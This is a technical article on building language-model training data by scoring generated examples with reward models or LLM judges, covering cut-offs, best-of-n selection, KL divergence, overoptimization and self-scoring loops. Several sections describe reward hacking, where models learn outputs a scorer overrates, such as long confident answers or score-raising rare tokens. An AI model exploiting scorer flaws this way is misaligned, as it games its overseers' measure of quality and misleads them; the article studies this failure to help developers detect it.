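# Filtering Generated Training Data by Reward Score, and the Risk When a Model Scores Itself

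## How generated training examples are scored, selected and trained on

Score-based filtering is a way of building training data for language models. A language model writes example instructions and answers, a scorer automatically rates each example, and developers train only on those that score well. The scorer may be a separate model. In self-scoring, it is the model being trained or a recent copy of it.

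Much of the method's appeal is that human-written text is limited and expensive to collect, while model-written text and machine scoring are cheap. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes how model-written data has gone from a niche supplement to a central ingredient of training. However, the score is only a proxy for true quality, meaning correct answers, code that passes its tests, or text that people judge to be good.

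### One round

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a single round, which it calls rejection sampling. Developers first gather prompts, the requests the model will answer. They often reuse prompts from an earlier training stage, but they can also have a model write new ones, either from a few human-written examples or, in instruction backtranslation, to fit existing texts. The model then generates several responses to each prompt, with some randomness so that the responses differ. Lambert reports that successful implementations use 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt. A scorer rates every response, and the developers use a selection rule to choose some of them and train the model on those. They may then use the new model to generate data for another round.

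In an invented example, the model writes four responses to the prompt "Why do we always see the same side of the Moon?", and a scorer rates each from 0 to 5.

| Response | Content | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two plain sentences: the Moon turns once on its axis in the time it takes to circle Earth | Yes | 3.6 |
| B | The same explanation, plus a note that Earth's gravity slowed the Moon's spin | Yes | 4.3 |
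| C | Three well-organised paragraphs built on the claim that the Moon does not spin | No | 4.6 |
| D | A list of the Moon's phases | Off topic | 1.2 |

The scorer has no access to the third column. Its scores are reasonable for three of the four responses, but it overrates C, which is fluent but wrong.

### Where the score comes from

A reward model is a language model that developers have adapted to output one number for the quality of a response. They fit it to comparisons, in which a person or another AI model has looked at two responses to the same prompt and picked the better one. The usual fit relies on the Bradley–Terry model of preference, which converts two scores into the probability that a rater picks one response over the other. Writing r for the score:

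P(B over A) = e^r(B) / (e^r(B) + e^r(A)) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)) over the comparisons. If the Moon scores came from such a model, they would imply a 67% chance that B is preferred to A and a 57% chance that C is preferred to B.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the result, as Lambert notes. Because each comparison is between responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt doesn't change the result either. The comparisons are therefore a much better guide to the ranking of responses to a single prompt than to whether a response scoring 4.3 on astronomy is as good as one scoring 4.3 on cookery. Any selection rule that compares scores across prompts has this weakness.

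A judge is a language model prompted to grade a response in words or points, often with a rubric. The rubric in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives up to five points, for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. None of these criteria explicitly requires the answer to be true, although a strict reading of expertise would, so response C could collect most of the points. Yuan and colleagues had each response graded three times and averaged the scores. Averaging reduces random error but not consistent bias, which is the larger problem with machine grading. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, and that the opposite is true of AI preference data.

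A judge can grade responses one at a time, compare two, or rank a whole list. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) warn in *LLMs-as-Judges* that these methods can give conflicting results. A response graded 5 may lose a direct comparison with one graded 4. Pairwise verdicts can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, so that no ranking fits them all.

Some pipelines replace the grader with an internal signal, such as likelihood, which is the probability that a model assigns to a text. Developers use likelihood mainly to discard incoherent examples. Another signal is agreement among a model's own samples. The pipeline in *DS²-Instruct* (2026) has a model answer each generated instruction several times, drops instructions whose answers are too inconsistent, and chooses the final response by majority vote. On the Moon prompt, a vote would select the correct answer, because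 two of the three responses that address the question say that the Moon spins, but if the model usually answered that it doesn't, the vote would select that error.

### Choosing what to keep

A cut-off is the minimum score an example needs to enter the training set, and the acceptance rate is the share of generated examples that meet it. *FineInstructions* (2026) uses a typical cut-off. An off-the-shelf judge model with 3.8 billion parameters grades instruction–answer pairs from 1 to 5, and the pipeline keeps those that score 4 or higher. The same cut-off is one of four common rules that developers could apply to the Moon responses.

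| Rule | What enters training |
|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off of 4 | B and C |
| Top quarter of the four responses | C |
| Best-of-n selection: the highest score among n samples, here n = 4 | C |
| Preference pair: highest score against lowest | C as preferred, D as rejected |

C is selected every time, but a correct answer is selected only under the fixed cut-off. Raising that cut-off to 4.5 would remove B and keep C, so a stricter cut-off does not help when the scorer mistakenly gives an answer a score at the top of the range.

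The rules also differ in how many responses they keep from each prompt. Best-of-n selection keeps one response from every prompt, however poor, while a fixed cut-off keeps none from a prompt whose responses all fall short. Developers who keep a top fraction usually take it from the whole pool, and Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each. Keeping the best response to each prompt yields scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Keeping the best five overall drops the last prompt, whose best score was 0.6, and takes two responses from the third. A pooled rule therefore tends to keep fewer responses from prompts on which the model does poorly or which the scorer scores too harshly.

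To test whether selecting by score helps, Lambert's companion code trains one model on the top-scoring responses and another on the same number of responses chosen at random. If the first does no better than the second, the scorer is adding nothing useful on those prompts.

### What the model learns from the selection

Fine-tuning on the kept examples uses the same loss as ordinary instruction training, adjusting the model to make the words of each kept response more probable after the prompt. In the usual set-up, the score isn't used again, so a response that barely passed counts as much as one that scored 5. Fine-tuning on C teaches the model both C's clear layout and its false claim. D affects training only by being absent from the data.

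Preference pairs do carry that information. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a model on pairs without a separate reinforcement learning step. Let g be the probability that the model now gives the preferred response, divided by the probability that a frozen reference copy gives it, and let b be the same ratio for the rejected response. The loss for the pair is

−log σ(β (log g − log b))

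where β is a constant that governs how far training moves the model from the reference copy. At the start g and b both equal 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. It falls as the gap between the two ratios widens, and pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round produce the largest updates.

DPO thus also trains the model away from the rejected response, and what the model learns depends on how the two responses differ. Training on C over D mostly teaches the model to stay on topic, because both fail as explanations. If D had not been sampled, A would have had the lowest score, and the pair would have trained the model towards an error and away from a correct answer.

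The loss also depends only on the gap, so it can fall even when C becomes less likely. If training doubles the probability of C and halves that of D, the loss drops to 0.626 with β at 0.1. It drops to the same value if C falls to 80% of its former probability and D to 20%. Lambert reports that in practice both probabilities often fall, the rejected response's more than the chosen one's, and that the freed probability may go to responses that appear nowhere in the data. It is not well known how much harm this does.

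### How close the scorer is to the model

Scorers vary in how much they depend on the trained model. An unrelated scorer, the least dependent kind, comes from a different developer and did not learn from the trained model's outputs or teach it.

A scorer from the same family is closer to the model being trained. *Instructions are all you need* (2025), for instance, uses a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the two start from much the same learned knowledge. A frozen earlier copy of the trained model is closer still, because it starts with nearly all of the model's knowledge and mistakes, but it does not change as the model trains. The closest scorer is the current model itself, scoring its own responses, so that every round of training updates generator and scorer together, as in the loop of Yuan and colleagues.

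Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how much a judge favors a student model trained on the outputs of a generator related to that judge. They had GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-flash each write responses to the same 30,000 prompts, trained one copy of the small model Mistral-7B on each set, and asked both large models to compare the two students. Their bias measure is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the two judges' average for that student. The bias was 23.6% when the generator and judge were the same model. When the generator had itself been trained on the judge's outputs, it was 19.3% or 22.3%, depending on whether the prompts were reused. It was 8.9% for judges from the same series as the generator, such as GPT-4-turbo for GPT-4o, and 2.8% for judges from an older series of the same family.

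The ordering is expected, but it comes from one student model and one pair of generators. When the generators were GPT-4o and Llama-3.3, the same test on the same student showed no bias (−0.1%), even when each model judged its own student. Li and colleagues also graded finished models rather than filtering training data. Still, a filter that used a judge with this bias would presumably keep too much text that resembles the judge's own.

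### Three claims about circularity

The worry that such training is circular bundles together three claims, and evidence for one of them does little to establish the others.

One claim is that scorer and generator share errors. A model that has absorbed the idea that the Moon does not spin will tend both to write C and to accept it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the arithmetic for two models that each judge the same false claims. If they wrongly accept a share p₁ and p₂ of those claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

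p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models check the same claims, and each accepts 20% of the false ones. If their errors are independent, both models accept 4% of the false claims. That share rises to 8.2% if their errors have a correlation of 0.26, and to 9.8% if the correlation is 0.36. If a model is paired with itself, the share is 20%, because the second check catches nothing the first missed.

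Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations across 15 open models, averaging one over pairs from the same family and the other over pairs from different families. They used simple classifiers that label statements true or false based on each model's internal activations. Choosing a partner from another family lowered the correlation but hardly changed the share of false claims that both models accepted, which went from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The checker's accuracy mattered more than its family. The models judged fixed statements, and Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors may overlap more when models judge each other's writing.

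Using an unrelated model as the scorer reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or base architecture, and also between models that are individually accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge from different vendors, but could not separate the effect of shared training from other causes, such as both judges reading rubrics too literally.

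A separate claim is that training selects for outputs that the scorer overrates, even when the scorer and the model are unrelated. Any scorer makes some mistakes, so a rule that keeps the highest-scoring responses will keep some whose scores are too high, as it did with C. Training then makes such responses more common. The resulting rise in score without a matching rise in true quality is called reward hacking.

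Lambert writes that the score typically keeps rising during training, while quality improves for a time and then declines. His examples are long, confident answers that are no more helpful, and rare tokens that a model repeats because they happen to raise the score. He also presents an experiment in which Anthropic researchers split a set of preference data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a language model against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer came with gains on the other. Both reward models had learned from the same kind of data, so some of the language model's gains came from quirks of the reward model used in training.

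The remaining claim, that an updated scorer may shift its own standard, applies only where training changes the scorer. Drift is a gradual change over training rounds in what the model writes or in what the scorer rewards, and in a self-scoring loop both can change together. If responses to the Moon prompt average 3.4 in one round and 4.1 two rounds later, the responses may have improved or the grading may have become more lenient, and developers cannot tell which from the scores alone. Freezing the scorer keeps the standard fixed, but it also prevents the scorer from getting better at judging as the model improves, which is the benefit Yuan and colleagues wanted. To distinguish a better model from more lenient grading, developers need a hidden check, a test of true quality that they never show to the scorer or use in training.

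## Theory: what a score cut-off does when the scorer is fixed

A frozen scorer applies the same standard in every round. The cut-off removes rejected responses from the training data, so accepted ones make up a larger share of it. The gain in true quality is harder to predict and depends mostly on the errors among the scorer's highest scores.

### How far a cut-off moves the data

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average, over responses drawn from the new distribution, of the natural logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its old one, and it is measured in nats.

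Suppose a cut-off accepts a fraction q of what a model writes. The accepted responses keep their proportions to one another, but they now make up the whole of the data, so each is 1/q times as common as before. Because that ratio is the same for every accepted response, the average is simply

KL = ln(1/q)

Keeping the top 10% of responses makes each accepted response ten times as common, so the filtered data has a KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, from the original data. The same calculation applies to any scorer, including a judge that gives whole-number grades. If 40% of responses earn a 4 or a 5, a cut-off of 4 gives a divergence of ln 2.5, or 0.92 nats.

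Developers usually treat this movement as a drawback. A model that moves a long way may lose abilities, and its responses may be of a kind that was rare in the scorer's training data.

Best-of-n selection costs less than its name suggests. Let u be the share of the model's output that scores below a given response. Before selection, u is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The best of n samples has density nuⁿ⁻¹ at u, which is also the ratio of new to old probability. The average of ln u for the winning response is −1/n, so the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) is

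KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Best-of-10 moves the data by 1.40 nats, against 2.30 for the top 10%, although both rules keep one response in ten. Best-of-10 moves it less because it keeps the best response from every batch, even a weak one. The chance that none of ten samples falls in the top tenth is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so about a third of the responses it keeps would have failed the cut-off. Best-of-n needs roughly 26 samples per batch to move the data by 2.30 nats.

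Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the best-of-n formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. For example, if a model has just two possible answers, each with probability one half, selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is close to exact when the model is unlikely to write the same response twice in n attempts, which is generally true of long open-ended answers but not of short factual ones. The cut-off formula does not require this condition.

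When developers apply one cut-off to a pool of many prompts to get better answers, they also change the mix of prompts. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and the cut-off accepts 18% of the responses to one and 2% of the responses to the other. The overall acceptance rate is 10%, so the total movement is still 2.30 nats, but 0.37 of those nats come from the changed mix of prompts, because 90% of the kept examples now answer the first prompt.

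All these figures describe the kept data. A model trained on this data changes by the same amount only if it learns to reproduce the data exactly.

### How much quality a cut-off gains

The simplest model of the gain assumes that score and true quality both follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and are imperfectly correlated. If both are scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5, responses that score s have an average quality of 0.5s.

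The top 10% of scores begin 1.28 standard deviations above the mean and average 1.755. The average quality of the accepted responses is about 0.88, so the cut-off improves quality, but only by half as much as it raises the score. About one accepted response in six is still worse than the average unfiltered one.

| Acceptance rate | KL divergence (nats) | Average score of kept responses | Average quality of kept responses |
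|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 1.755 | 0.88 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 3.37 | 1.68 |

Returns diminish quickly as the cut-off gets stricter. Keeping the top 1% of responses instead of the top 10% requires generating ten times as many for each one kept, and adds 0.45 to average quality. Another tenfold increase in responses generated adds 0.35.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that if scores have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, moving the distribution by a given KL divergence can raise the average score by at most √(2 KL) standard deviations under any selection rule. At 2.30 nats, the limit is 2.15. The 10% cut-off reaches 1.755 and best-of-26 reaches about 1.98, so best-of-n raises the score more for the same KL divergence. For the same amount of sampling, however,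 the cut-off raises it more. With ten samples for every response kept, the cut-off gets an average score of 1.755, while best-of-10 gets 1.54.

In this model, a stricter cut-off never reduces average quality, because the average quality of the kept samples is the correlation times their average score, which rises with the cut-off. Even filtering with a scorer whose correlation is 0.1 raises average quality slightly. If real scorers behaved like this, the only reasons to stop raising the cut-off would be the extra sampling required and the loss of variety.

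### The fall that Gao and colleagues measured

Real scorers behave differently. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the classic measurement. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores "gold". This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90% of those labels and used them as proxies for the gold model. They then selected responses by proxy score and recorded how the gold score changed.

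As selection became stricter, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α is the initial rate of gain and β is the rate at which further selection reduces it (this β is unrelated to the one in DPO). The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β. KL divergence is the square of d, so the gain is back to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

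One of their test prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The larger sample contained a wrong answer that the proxy scored far above the correct one. Results for single prompts are erratic, however, and at n = 30,000 the winner was a sentence about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The smooth curve appears only in the average over many prompts.

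Ordinary filtering lies at the low end of the range that Gao and colleagues tested. Best-of-10 to best-of-30 moves the data by 1.4 to 2.4 nats, and a 10% cut-off moves it by 2.3. Whether the gold score peaks beyond that depends on the scorer. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and proxies trained on more comparisons gave higher gold scores that fell less. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance.

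The figures in nats don't carry over from one training method to another. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to reach its peak and to fall from it. So a developer cannot convert the KL divergence at which a reinforcement learning run went wrong into a safe acceptance rate.

The same rise and fall appears when developers replace reinforcement learning with methods such as DPO, which train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters on pairs of summaries, using DPO and two related methods. They then had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. When they let the models move far from their starting point, most runs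 did best after a quarter of the first pass through the data and then got worse.

### Which errors cause a fall

In the Gaussian model, large scoring errors are as rare as large differences in quality. A scorer that occasionally makes large errors can fail under a strict cut-off, even if it is much more accurate on typical responses than the scorer in that model.

A scorer could measure quality perfectly, except that it adds 6 points to one response in every 1,000, chosen at random. Its correlation with true quality would be 0.98. The table compares it with the noisy Gaussian scorer.

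| Acceptance rate | Average quality, noisy scorer (correlation 0.5) | Average quality, accurate scorer with rare large errors (correlation 0.98) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.88 | 1.74 |
| 1% | 1.33 | 2.43 |
| 0.1% | 1.68 | 0.17 |

At a 10% acceptance rate, overrated responses make up 1% of the kept data and do little harm. At a 0.1% acceptance rate, they make up 97%, and almost all of the gain is lost. The damage begins when the acceptance rate approaches the rate of large errors. An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss errors that affect one response in 1,000.

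*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this, treating the score as true quality plus an independent error. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the errors are heavy-tailed and quality has a much lighter tail, the average quality of accepted responses returns to that of the unfiltered data as the cut-off rises without limit, because an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit as the cut-off does. An error of one fixed size, as in the invented scorer, isn't heavy-tailed by this definition, but it has the same effect as a heavy-tailed error over the range in the table.

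Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random text, and the larger one also scored 16,000 sequences from a Llama chat model. They then used an optimization method to search for text that the larger model would score unusually highly. Most of the score distributions looked Gaussian, although the larger model's distribution on random text was ambiguous, and they found no enormous rewards in the search. This is only mild evidence against heavy tails, because even a thorough search covers a tiny part of all possible text.

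If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the theorem rules out the fall that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors probably depend on quality. They give an example of a scorer that is right on average at every level of quality. It makes no error on very good or very bad responses, but it adds random error, with a standard deviation of 2, to responses within one standard deviation of the average. Average responses are so common that, as the cut-off rises, those with large positive errors soon outnumber the excellent ones. Raising the cut-off from a score of 1 to a score of 3 cuts the acceptance rate from 37% to 5% and the average quality of accepted responses from 0.74 to 0.34. This drop in quality doesn't require any individual error to be extreme.

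Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to unfamiliar responses. For example, a reward model may have been trained on data in which longer answers were always better. Strict selection then favours answers much longer than any in those data, and the reward model continues to reward extra length even though it no longer helps. Rafailov and colleagues list the same cause along with spurious correlations, features that happened to accompany good answers in the training data.

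This explanation applies less strongly to a single cut-off than to other training methods, because a cut-off can only make rare responses more common by selecting from what the model already writes. Even so, a response that appears once in 60,000 samples may be unlike anything in the scorer's training data. Each round of training on the kept responses and sampling again moves the model's responses further from that data.

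### How strict a cut-off a scorer can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they found no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If developers fit a scorer to M comparisons and allow the model to move by K nats, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

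The smaller of K and log M sets the limit. When K is smaller, the model hasn't moved far enough to use everything the scorer has learned. Once K exceeds log M, the model has already used all of it, so stricter selection brings no further gain.

The proof treats responses as a large collection in which quality follows a Gaussian distribution. Only a share c of the collection is relevant to any one prompt. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2cM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons reveal nothing about the rest, so no selection rule can do better than find the best of those 2cM, and the best of m Gaussian draws is on average no more than √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the mean. Adding the limit from KL divergence gives a maximum gain, in standard deviations, of

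√(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2cM)))

Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a scorer that come within a constant factor of this maximum, so the bound cannot be tightened by more than that factor. Under this bound, doubling the data-limited gain requires raising cM to its fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million.

Aouad and colleagues followed the experimental design of Gao and colleagues with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the human judges. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them to make up to 300,000 comparisons. They then fitted proxies with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 of those comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 responses, applied best-of-n selection with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold gain each proxy reached.

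For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 80.3% for growth proportional to √M and 57.1% for growth proportional to M. The evidence for very slow growth is strong, but it is weaker for the exact formula. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, and it did slightly better than √(log M) when Aouad and colleagues added random errors to the smallest proxy's labels. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) did better in the tests. Gold scores on the four prompts they examined more closely weren't exactly Gaussian, so the law seems to hold even when its assumptions aren't fully met.

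For a cut-off, K is ln(1/q). Aouad and colleagues advise letting K grow in step with ln(cM), and setting the two equal gives

q ≈ 1/(cM)

A scorer can justify keeping as few as about one response in cM. With 100,000 comparisons and one response in 1,000 relevant to the prompt, cM is 100, so there is no reason to go below an acceptance rate of about 1%. If only one response in 20,000 is relevant, cM is 5 and the limit is 20%. Keeping 10% of responses would be reasonable in the first case but too strict in the second. The same scorer may therefore support a strict cut-off on common topics but only a lenient one on topics its comparisons barely cover, which is another argument against using the same cut-off for every topic.

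This is only a guide to the order of magnitude. Aouad and colleagues treat c as a stylised quantity and do not estimate it. Their experiment tests how the height of the peak grows with M, using the best n in each case, but does not directly test the advice about K. The theory also describes a scorer that makes the best possible use of its comparisons. With such a scorer, quality levels off beyond the limit, but with an ordinary reward model it can fall.

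Factors other than the number of comparisons also matter. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) fitted two kinds of judge to the same labelled pairs of stories, one that gave its verdict immediately and one that wrote out its reasoning first. They then used each frozen judge to train story-writing models by DPO on fresh pairs. A larger, 32-billion-parameter judge supplied the gold ratings.

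The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold judge on a fixed test set, but the direct judges produced better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons. With 4-billion-parameter judges and writers, the writer trained by the direct judge peaked at a gold rating of 961. The one trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by the end of the main run. A writer trained by the same reasoning model without judge training was then rated higher, at 542, even though judge training had raised the model's agreement with the gold judge from 60% to 83%. The two kinds of judge learned by different methods, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. It does show that accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor predictor of how well a scorer works as the writing changes. The invented scorer with a correlation of 0.98 suggests the same.

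### When too much of the kept data is wrong

Average quality is a natural measure for essays and stories, but for questions with right and wrong answers, the share of kept answers that are wrong is more direct. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) proved in *Beyond Model Collapse* that, under idealized conditions, this share has a sharp threshold below which training on filtered data succeeds completely and above which it fails completely.

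Suppose the generator gives a wrong answer with probability p. The filter keeps a share φ of the right answers and a share ψ of the wrong ones, so ψ is its false-positive rate. Of everything generated, (1 − p)φ is right and kept, and pψ is wrong and kept. Training succeeds if p is below the breakdown point

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

At this point, half of the kept set is wrong. Setting the two kept shares equal gives pψ = (1 − p)φ, and solving for p gives the same expression, φ/(φ + ψ). Without a filter, φ and ψ are both 1, so the breakdown point is 0.5. A perfect filter has ψ = 0, which raises the breakdown point to 1.

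A filter that keeps 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has a breakdown point of 0.75.

| Generator's error rate p | Right and kept | Wrong and kept | Wrong share of kept set | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 36% | 18% | 33% | Success |
| 0.75 | 22.5% | 22.5% | 50% | Breakdown point |
| 0.80 | 18% | 24% | 57% | Failure |

At p = 0.6 the generator is wrong more often than right, and training on its unfiltered answers would fail. The imperfect filter removes enough wrong answers for training to work. At p = 0.8 the same filter reduces the share of wrong answers from 80% to 57%, which is still too high for training to work.

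Only the ratio of ψ to φ affects the breakdown point. A filter that keeps 9% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones has the same p* of 0.75, although it discards far more data. A stricter cut-off helps only if it removes wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. If the scorer's largest errors are among its highest scores, a stricter cut-off can remove right answers at the higher rate, as raising it to 4.5 did in the Moon example.

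The all-or-nothing outcome comes from the assumptions. The task has two equally common classes, and the model being trained is a linear classifier that learns only from generated labels, with infinite data. The filter treats both classes alike and decides on each example independently. Random errors then cancel out if they are in the minority, and the classifier agrees with the best possible one on every test example. If most labels are wrong, it learns the opposite of the truth and scores zero.

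Several of these assumptions fail for language models. Most questions have many possible wrong answers, so "the opposite of the truth" has no clear meaning, and wrong answers that disagree with one another may do less harm than the theorem implies. The theorem also assumes that each response is selected independently, which excludes best-of-n, where one response is kept because the others scored lower.

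The most important assumption may be that errors don't cluster. The theorem covers data in which any two examples of the same class are about equally similar, so no topic can have an unusually high error rate. A language model's errors are more likely to be concentrated in subjects it misunderstands. A generator could be wrong 10% of the time overall, which would seem far from the breakdown point with the filter above, but wrong 80% of the time on questions about the Moon. In that case, 57% of the kept answers about the Moon would still be wrong, and the model could learn those errors while improving on other subjects.

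The threshold becomes less sharp when data is finite. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, filters with a higher p* consistently gave better classifiers, and they later tested whether p* predicts results with language models. Surprisingly, with a weak filter, a classifier trained on about 10,000 selected examples did better than one trained on more. One plausible reason is that a small sample is enough to average out random errors, while a larger one also teaches the classifier the filter's consistent mistakes.

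## Theory: what happens when a model scores its own data round after round

When developers repeatedly generate data, score it and train on it, several rounds of mild filtering can add up to very strict selection, even if the scorer never changes. When the model scores its own data, the scoring standard changes as the model changes, and the result depends heavily on which answers the model favoured at the start.

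### Repeated selection under a fixed reward

If the model learns to reproduce the kept data exactly, a fixed cut-off has an effect only in the first round, because everything the new model writes passes it. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) formalizes a loop of this kind, with one answer per question. Later rounds of such a loop change the model only to the extent that it learned the kept data imperfectly in earlier rounds.

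Rules that rank responses against each other get stricter with each round. Keeping the top 10% for three rounds leaves the top 0.1% of what the original model wrote. Best-of-10 compounds similarly, since the best of ten responses that are each the best of ten is the best of 100. Five rounds amount to best-of-100,000, although the developers have sampled only 50 responses per prompt in total. This is stricter than anything Gao and colleagues tested. Three rounds at 10% would also bring the invented scorer with rare large errors to the point where it lost almost all its benefit.

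Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a softer rule. A person sees K candidates and picks one, with probabilities proportional to e^r, where r is a candidate's reward. Their example is people choosing among four generated images, but the mathematics applies to any fixed scorer. As K grows, one round of selection and exact retraining approaches

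pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · e^r(x) / (average of e^r under pₜ)

After t rounds, the probability of a response x is proportional to p₀(x) · e^(t·r(x)), where p₀(x) is its probability under the starting model and r(x) is its reward. Reinforcement learning that maximizes average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model ends at a distribution proportional to p₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β). The two distributions are the same when β = 1/t, so ten rounds of selection are equivalent to reinforcement learning with a KL weight of 0.1. Each additional round therefore has the same effect as lowering the KL weight, even though the training code contains no KL penalty.

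Suppose the model writes each of the four Moon responses equally often at first, and let r be each response's score.

| Rounds | Average score | Share of correct responses (A and B) | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.43 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 4.27 | 52% | 47% |
| 2 | 4.42 | 41% | 59% |
| 5 | 4.54 | 19% | 81% |
| 10 | 4.59 | 5% | 95% |

The first round mostly removes the off-topic D, which helps the correct responses slightly. Later rounds mostly remove correct responses.

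Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The variance goes to zero, and the model converges to its original distribution restricted to the highest-scoring responses, provided that the original distribution gave them some probability. The theorem concerns only reward, and in the Moon example the model converges to always writing C.

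A reward can also change the data in ways that nobody specified. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Each round, they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. The reward was a classifier's confidence in whichever class it assigned. The mix of classes still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

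Mixing in reference data, such as human-written text or samples from the original model, limits the damage. If selected output makes up a share s of each round's data and a fixed reference distribution supplies the rest, no response can fall below 1 − s times its reference probability. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the average of e^r stays above its reference level. If s is less than 1/K, the model's KL divergence from the reference never exceeds

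−ln(1 − (K − 1)s/(1 − s))

With four candidates and 20% selected data, the limit is 1.39 nats, however many rounds the developers run. At 25% or more, the theorem gives no limit. In the image experiment, a mixture in which one third of the images were selected kept the classes roughly even, while the reward rose and then levelled off.

Later work qualifies these results. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) allows for raters who disagree, and proves that the mixed loop settles at a fixed point if the pool of candidates is infinite. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) argues that reference data only partly restores lost variety, and proposes alternating between conflicting rewards. Reward may also fail to rise when models train on each other's outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang,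 Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that in a system of two such models, adding more curated data to one model's training can lower that model's long-run reward.

### The no-new-information objection

It is not obvious how a model could learn anything from rewards it supplies itself. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) bases this objection on the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a variable cannot increase the information it carries about anything else. If a model writes, scores and trains on its own data with no other input, its successor depends only on the old model and random noise. The successor therefore cannot contain more information about astronomy, say, than the old model did. This argument assumes there is no outside input, so it does not apply when training includes outside data or a check against correct answers.

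Any gain has to come from selection. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that a model that perfectly imitated its own unfiltered output would not change.

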